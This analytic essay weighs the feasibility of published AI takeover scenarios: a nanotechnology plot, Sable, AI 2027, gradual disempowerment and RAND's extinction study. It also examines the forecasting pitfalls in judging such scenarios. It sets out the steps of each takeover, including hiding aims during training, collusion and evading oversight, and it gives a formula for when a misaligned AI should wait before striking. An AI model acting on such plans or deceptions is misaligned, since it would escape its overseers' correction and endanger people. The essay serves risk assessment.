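The most important factor is that the Towers of Hanoi has a known method. A player can move the smallest disc in a fixed direction on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. The player doesn't have to remember how the discs reached their current position, so the work can be divided into tiny jobs. Debugging, METR's example, is different because what someone should try next depends on what they have already tried. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* acknowledges that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle.

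Copies of an AI could still vote on the wording of a message to an official before sending it. The vote might remove a slip, such as a contradiction with an earlier message. But if all the copies had the same wrong idea of the official, voting could not correct their prediction of how that person would react. The FSB had a similar problem before the invasion of Ukraine, because more analysts reading the same surveys would probably have reached the same conclusion about Ukrainian loyalty.

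Voting is therefore a strong answer to the claim that a long plan must fail because small errors build up. It works well for digital work whose results a computer can check, such as writing and testing software or keeping accounts. But Titotal's objection is mostly about model error, which voting does little to reduce.

### Estimating the whole from its parts

Safety testers often want to know whether a model could complete a dangerous task that it has never completed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues tried to estimate this in 2024 by dividing tasks into milestones. They prepared a starting state for each milestone and ran the agent from it ten times. They combined the results into an upper estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task in one attempt.

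Two early versions of Google's Gemini failed every run at all four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". The method put each model's chance of completing the task below one in 2,700. If a model had instead failed the whole task ten times, the same analysis would have shown only that its chance was below about 28%. The first figure is much lower partly because there were forty runs, but mostly because the method multiplies four uncertain chances together as if they were independent.

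Højmark and colleagues found later in 2024 that estimates based on milestones can be too low. The state that testers prepare may differ from the one an agent would reach by itself. An agent that has written the first half of a program might find the second half easier than one that starts from someone else's code, or it might take a route that skips a milestone. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps would also have badly underestimated Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's 32-step range.

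For Zhao's arithmetic chains, multiplying success rates erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating how often the model would finish. Qwen3-8B completed 24 steps in 87% of runs. If the next 24 steps had been just as easy, it would have completed all 48 in about 76% of runs (0.87 × 0.87). Zhao's results imply that it did so in at most 22%.

An agent working on a network or a program can often test its work, go back and try another route, but in a chain of sums one undetected error spoils everything after it. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps will tend to underestimate an agent that can retry and overestimate one whose errors go undetected. A takeover plan would probably contain both kinds of work. Much of the hacking and programming would allow second attempts, but keeping a conspiracy secret would be closer to the chain of sums, because one message to the wrong person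 could expose it.

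## Published AI takeover scenarios, step by step

Several writers have described an AI takeover in enough detail for readers to ask whether anyone has done each step before. Four of these accounts are widely discussed, and they differ in how quickly the takeover happens and whether anybody plans it.

The shortest published takeover scenario is Yudkowsky's, from 2022. An AI with internet access designs biological molecules, orders them from commercial suppliers, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI to combine them. The molecules form a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves, spread unnoticed around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do, meaning that such an AI might find a better method.

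Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable learns to hide its aims during training, copies itself out of its developer's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. People then rely on AI to find treatments and replace sick workers. Sable eventually runs the economy and develops technology that leaves no room for people. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of the book's three parts to this story instead of to evidence.

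*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In the darker of its two endings, one of these systems builds a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor wins the US government's trust. The successor uses an arms race with China to justify building huge numbers of robots, and secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Once the robots can run the economy, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

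In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a route to AI takeover that involves no plot. In their scenario, companies, governments and audiences hand work over to AI because it is cheaper or better. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. As that need disappears, people lose influence until they can no longer get it back. One of Kulveit's co-authors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, whether they happen quickly or gradually.

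### Sorting the steps

The table sorts the main steps by whether a human or machine has done them before. "Similar scale" means the scale required in the story. For example, deceiving one laboratory worker counts as familiar because the nanotechnology story involves deceiving only one.

| Story | Done before at a similar scale | Done only at a smaller scale | Never done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Ordering custom molecules; getting one person to help unknowingly | Designing proteins that assemble themselves | Building a molecular factory; making self-copying machines with it; killing everyone at once |
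| Sable | Stealing or earning money; hiring and deceiving helpers | Hiding aims during training; running copies on outside computers; replacing missing workers | Causing an engineered pandemic; running an economy without people; developing technology that displaces humanity |
| *AI 2027* | Advising a government; expanding industry in an arms race | Doing most of a company's AI research; colluding with a rival behind both employers' backs | Building a powerful successor with a hidden loyalty; killing nearly everyone; running an economy without people |
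| Gradual route | Replacing workers with machines; leaving decisions to software few people understand; adopting a technology because rivals have it | Getting news and advice from AI; governing without needing citizens' taxes; using AI to police other AI | People permanently losing influence over the economy, culture and state together |

Several entries in the middle column are recent. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, mentions a case of Anthropic's Claude scheming to protect itself from unwanted training. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It also cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their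 actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Both Sable and the AI in *AI 2027* have all these skills.

The class of some steps depends on how they are described. Nobody has caused a pandemic with an engineered disease, but people have carried out small biological attacks, and natural epidemics have killed large parts of populations, as smallpox did in Mexico. If the step were described only as "a biological attack", it would move to the middle column, but that description would leave out the need to predict how a new disease will behave among millions of people. Similarly, algae already copy themselves using sunlight and air, so self-copying machines are possible in principle, but no engineer has designed one from scratch.

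Collusion between rivals could be classed as either familiar or unprecedented. Great powers have made secret pacts before, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in 1939 when they agreed to divide eastern Europe. In *AI 2027*, however, the systems that make the pact are deceiving the governments they work for. Managers of rival companies have colluded while deceiving their employers, but officials of two rival superpowers do not seem to have done the same to their governments.

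Taking over existing robots is closer to hacking than to running an economy. RAND warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, and has worked through a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. If robots were already widespread, an attacker could skip much of the construction described in *AI 2027*, but it would still have to keep the machines supplied and repaired.

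Counting only what AI systems have done would make the largest change. Few AI systems have run a large fraud, and none has served as a government's most trusted adviser, so much of the left-hand column would move to the right. That move is more justified for some steps than for others. A fraudulent email that fools its reader works the same way whoever wrote it. But an official deciding whether to trust a machine with the country's defence is in a new situation, and long experience with human advisers may be a poor guide.

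### Would nanotechnology take decades of experiments?

Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) appeared a week after Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story and criticized its hardest steps. Sokolsky divided the plan into engineering tasks, such as designing the molecules for the tiny factory and adapting them to what suppliers can make. The story assumes that an AI could do all these tasks without the trial and error that human inventors need.

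To estimate how long the trial and error might take, Sokolsky compared improvements on known technology with entirely new technology, and put the nanotechnology story in the second group. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, drawing on decades of experience. The Wright brothers needed four years to make their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Vaccines made from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Once the method existed, Moderna needed only 45 days to get from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to a first batch of vaccine.

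An AI would also need people to carry out its experiments. A reader whom Sokolsky quotes pointed out that no factory is so automated that an AI could take it over and make a different product. Workers have to adjust the machines, bring in materials and assemble the results. Even with specialised machinery, a computer chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make. Sokolsky predicted that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers. An AI that attacked sooner would risk destroying the supply chains that kept it running.

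Sokolsky's intervals are a crude measure of difficulty, because inventors also spend years waiting for money, customers and better materials. An AI could work on many designs at once, and it would need a working device but not customers. The mRNA example shows how much time experience can save researchers. But it also supports Sokolsky's main point, because somebody had to gain that experience through experiments.

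Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, as a sign that a powerful AI could solve such problems by calculation. Sokolsky replied that it predicted only one stable shape for each protein and could not handle groups of proteins or molecules attached to proteins. A version released in 2024 can predict many of these combinations, which weakens that part of the objection. Knowing the shape of a part is still different from knowing how a machine made of many such parts will behave. In the Castle Bravo test, physicists who had already exploded one large hydrogen device underestimated the yield of a new design by a factor of two and a half.

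Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could not make a million failed attempts at nanotechnology. He concludes that any system able to build it must be very good at applying what it knows to new conditions. This describes the ability the plan requires, but it is not evidence that intelligence alone could supply it. Other readers suggested a middle position. Machine learning already reduces the number of experiments needed in drug development and materials science, and an AI might order a few more rounds of tests whenever it got stuck. The main questions are then how many rounds it would need and whether anyone would notice what they were for.

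Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that a takeover does not depend on nanotechnology. In an online exchange, he suggested that a superintelligent AI could quickly earn or steal money, break into most computer systems and get people to work for it by hiring, bribing, threatening or tricking them. It could use these people to stop anyone building a rival AI and to start pandemics. It would not need to replace the world's industry first, because it could rebuild slowly afterwards.

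His opponent answered that the AI's robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. Byrnes then imagined that every human was dead and one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, was running on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controlling two robots. It could collect more chips, panels and parts from empty houses and data centres, and run another copy of itself on each new chip. The opponent replied that power generators would break down too, and that automating enough of the economy to make people unnecessary would take time, giving people a chance to control the AI. When Byrnes pointed out that the solar panel needed no power grid, the opponent conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and with great difficulty.

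Byrnes's version replaces the molecular factory with another step that nobody has done, rebuilding industry from scrap. This step leaves much more room for error, because no opponent would be left to exploit a mistake and a robot that failed to repair a solar panel could try again the next day. The pandemic, by contrast, would have to work while people could still respond. Novelty therefore matters most when a step can't be retried. By that measure, Byrnes's plan is easier than Yudkowsky's, but it still depends on a one-shot attack that has no close precedent.

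### RAND's study of extinction

A RAND team studied whether an AI could kill everyone and published its study in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

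The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises what the study concluded about each route.

| Route | What the AI would have to do | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Enter or deceive the chain of command | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Disease | Create and spread it, then reach isolated survivors | Could not tell how likely, but could not rule it out |
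| Deliberate heating of the climate | Organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it | A true extinction threat, but unclear what AI would add |

According to Vermeer, even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The study also covered combinations, such as a disease followed by nuclear attacks on the places where people survived.

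The team concluded that every route to extinction required an AI with four capabilities: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people without discovery, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. The team considered extinction very hard to bring about, but not impossible, and did not think the risk justified halting AI development.

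The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, killing about 1,150 of the country's nine million people (about 0.01%), and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control by forcing a similar surrender could decide later whether to keep people alive.

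A takeover-scale action requires lasting control, not extinction. An AI that ruled through people would not need to survive without them, so it could do without at least one of RAND's four capabilities and skip some of the least familiar steps in the table. But the Dutch example is a poor guide to how easily people surrender, because the German army was already inside the country, its threat to bomb more cities was believable, and the occupation lasted only five years. Britain did not surrender even though German bombing killed about 40,000 civilians there in 1940 and 1941.

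### Does multiplying the stages mislead?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that people can make an event look unlikely by listing the steps it requires, giving each a probability and multiplying. Readers could make this mistake with RAND's four capabilities. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver, a statistician who forecasts elections. In August 2015 Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had done four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of completing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

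Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. For example, a Trump who had won most of the primaries would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was judging in August. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the result that don't require every listed stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

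Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, for using stages to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. This is reasonable, since one famous failure does not show that a forecasting method usually fails.

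People also often make the opposite error of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The Sable story and *AI 2027* could mislead readers in the same way, because each detail makes them more vivid but less likely to be exactly right. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on Yudkowsky's argument, warns that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be more easily persuaded by a misleading list of stages.

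The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog applied the method to AI in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Harms discusses at length.

| Stage on the way to catastrophe | Probability, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not make them safe | 30% |
| Better safety methods do not work either | 30% |
| People do not shut the AI down after near misses | 40% |
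| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The product is 2.6%, a risk the blogger considers insanely high. Harms thinks it is still far too low, because the estimates do not fully account for the earlier failures. If ordinary training had failed, for instance, some of the blogger's reasons for trusting better methods would already have proved wrong. If this raised the third figure to 60%, and the fourth rose to 70% because people who had missed these problems were also less likely to act on near misses, the product would be 9%. Harms also points out that the list omits other routes to disaster, including gradual disempowerment and deliberate misuse, to which the blogger separately gave an 8% chance.

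Another writer uses an invented dialogue to apply the objection to pessimists. One character argues that about two dozen things will change once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that people cannot get them all right the first time. The other asks whether this is also a multiple-stage fallacy. If people had an independent 95% chance of handling each change, they would have only a 29% chance of handling all 24. The danger looks overwhelming mainly because the argument divides it into 24 parts. If one general method dealt with most of the changes, the chance of handling them all could be much higher.

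*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of routes can also exaggerate a risk. Someone who slightly overestimates each of many routes and adds them together will greatly overestimate the total. People rarely do this sum explicitly. They are more likely to say that an AI has many ways to win and leave the reader to imagine the total.

The routes in the published stories are also less independent than they look. Suppose an AI has three plans, each with a 20% chance of success. If the plans were independent and the AI tried them all, the chance that at least one worked would be 49%. But suppose all three require the AI to hide its intentions, which it has a 25% chance of doing, and each would then work 80% of the time. Each plan still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 25%. Sable and the AI in *AI 2027* both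 need to stay hidden for a long time, as does Yudkowsky's nanotechnologist. Staying hidden is the conspiracy titotal chose as an example of a backflip step, and having more plans would not make it much easier.

### Waiting, practising and acting too soon

An AI that expected to fail at some step could keep behaving well until it was more capable. How long it could wait would depend on the risks of delay. Its developer could retrain it and change its aims, replace it with a newer model or discover its plan, and another AI might take over first.

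If the AI cares only about succeeding, it should wait another year when

*p*(next year) × (1 − *r*) > *p*(now)

where *p* is its chance of success if it acts and *r* is its risk of losing the opportunity during the year. Suppose that its chance is 10% now and would be 20, 35, 48, 58 and 65% after one to five years. With a 5% yearly risk of losing the opportunity, it would wait at least five years. With a 30% risk, it would do best to act after two years, when its chance was only 35%. An AI in a hurry would therefore attempt a takeover with several steps still poorly practised, even if it understood its own weaknesses perfectly.

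Titotal argues that some AI systems would not understand their weaknesses, and that the most overconfident would attack first. In one simulation, 1,000 hostile systems each estimate how long they need to prepare. Their estimates average ten years, the correct figure, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack usually comes after a little less than four years. It would probably fail, but it would alert people to the danger and might prompt other systems to attack early. Titotal compares the likely response to the increase in airport security after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the decline of nuclear power after Chernobyl.

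This argument depends on many systems having independent errors. If each is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that none attacks too early is about one in 1,000 with ten systems and one in eight with three. Thousands of copies of one model might share the same estimate and so count as one system. Titotal also found that the first attack could come from a capable system if AI improved quickly and the early models expected to need many decades.

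Failed takeover attempts might also be rare because of how AIs are trained. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a range of bad behaviour, from flattering users and hiding errors in records to disempowering everyone. Developers who catch the smaller offences will train the AI not to commit them. The AI may then learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody can detect or punish it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, does not know which is more likely. In the second case, a half-hearted takeover attempt would be a mistake for the AI, so people might see very few. He still expects clear experimental evidence beforehand if the danger is real.

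A warning helps only if people act on it. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that people would shut AI down after near misses. Axios notes that investors and competitors are pressing AI companies to keep building, and the malicious behaviour it describes has not stopped them. Such incidents are much smaller than the deadly attacks titotal has in mind, so a worse one could still provoke a much stronger response. Even then, the response might be badly aimed, as when Ukraine had a warning about Hostomel airport but still left conscripts to defend it.

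Barnett and colleagues think people will have plenty of chances to learn. They reject the sharp line Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before and after an AI could kill everyone, and expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not conquer the world. Developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and correcting them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in continued development.

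Their history is good evidence about faults that users can see, but weaker evidence about a system that hides its faults, because correcting the visible ones might leave the rest in place. A long middle period would also give an AI time to practise. Its customers would pay it to negotiate, write software and manage staff, and it could learn from the results without arousing suspicion. But it could not openly practise turning against those customers, and any safe rehearsal would leave out how they would react when they realised what was happening.

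The fictional AIs deal with the shortage of time by preserving their aims. Sable influences its own training, and the AI in *AI 2027* builds a successor that shares its aims. Either method would let an AI wait and practise other steps, but each is also a difficult step that has to work early, while the developer can still inspect the system and start again.

### The gradual route

In the gradual route, people provide the time themselves. Six of its seven entries in the table have happened at some scale, more than in any other story, and most are ordinary business decisions. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900, and about one in fifty did a century later. Software already does a large share of financial market trading. A state that needs little tax from its citizens can end up allowing them little say, as many governments that live on oil revenue do.

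These precedents are good guides to each change on its own. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines found other jobs, and they could still vote and strike. Oil states need little tax, but they still need soldiers, engineers and officials. In each case, people who lost one source of influence kept some others. On the gradual route, people lose all of them for the same reason, which is that AI does the work.

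Suppose people can protect their interests through their wages, their votes or the threat to stop work, and each protection fails in one society in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in one society in a thousand. If one cause removes all three, they could fail together in nearly one society in ten. Records of how often each protection failed in the past would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because nothing in the past removed all three at once.

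The result is therefore less familiar than the result of a violent takeover. Cortés and the Chilean generals of 1973 created governments that ruled people by force, as many others in history have. All of these governments needed people to grow food, carry weapons and keep accounts. No state has ever been able to function with only a tiny fraction of its population, so conquests and coups provide little evidence about how such a state would treat the people it didn't need.

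AI systems in control might treat people well. Christiano points out that most people already live among systems they don't understand, such as warehouses and data centres, which isn't bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take control, but people have made sure beforehand that the systems would not try. In his pessimistic version, AI systems run the factories, fight the wars and police one another, then turn against people at about the same time. That ending adds a coordinated step that nobody has practised, so some of titotal's objection applies to it.

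The objection is much weaker against the version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no AI needs a plan. Each company or ministry only has to predict, usually from plenty of experience, that a machine will do a particular job more cheaply. Thousands of these predictions could be correct without anyone having predicted their combined effect.
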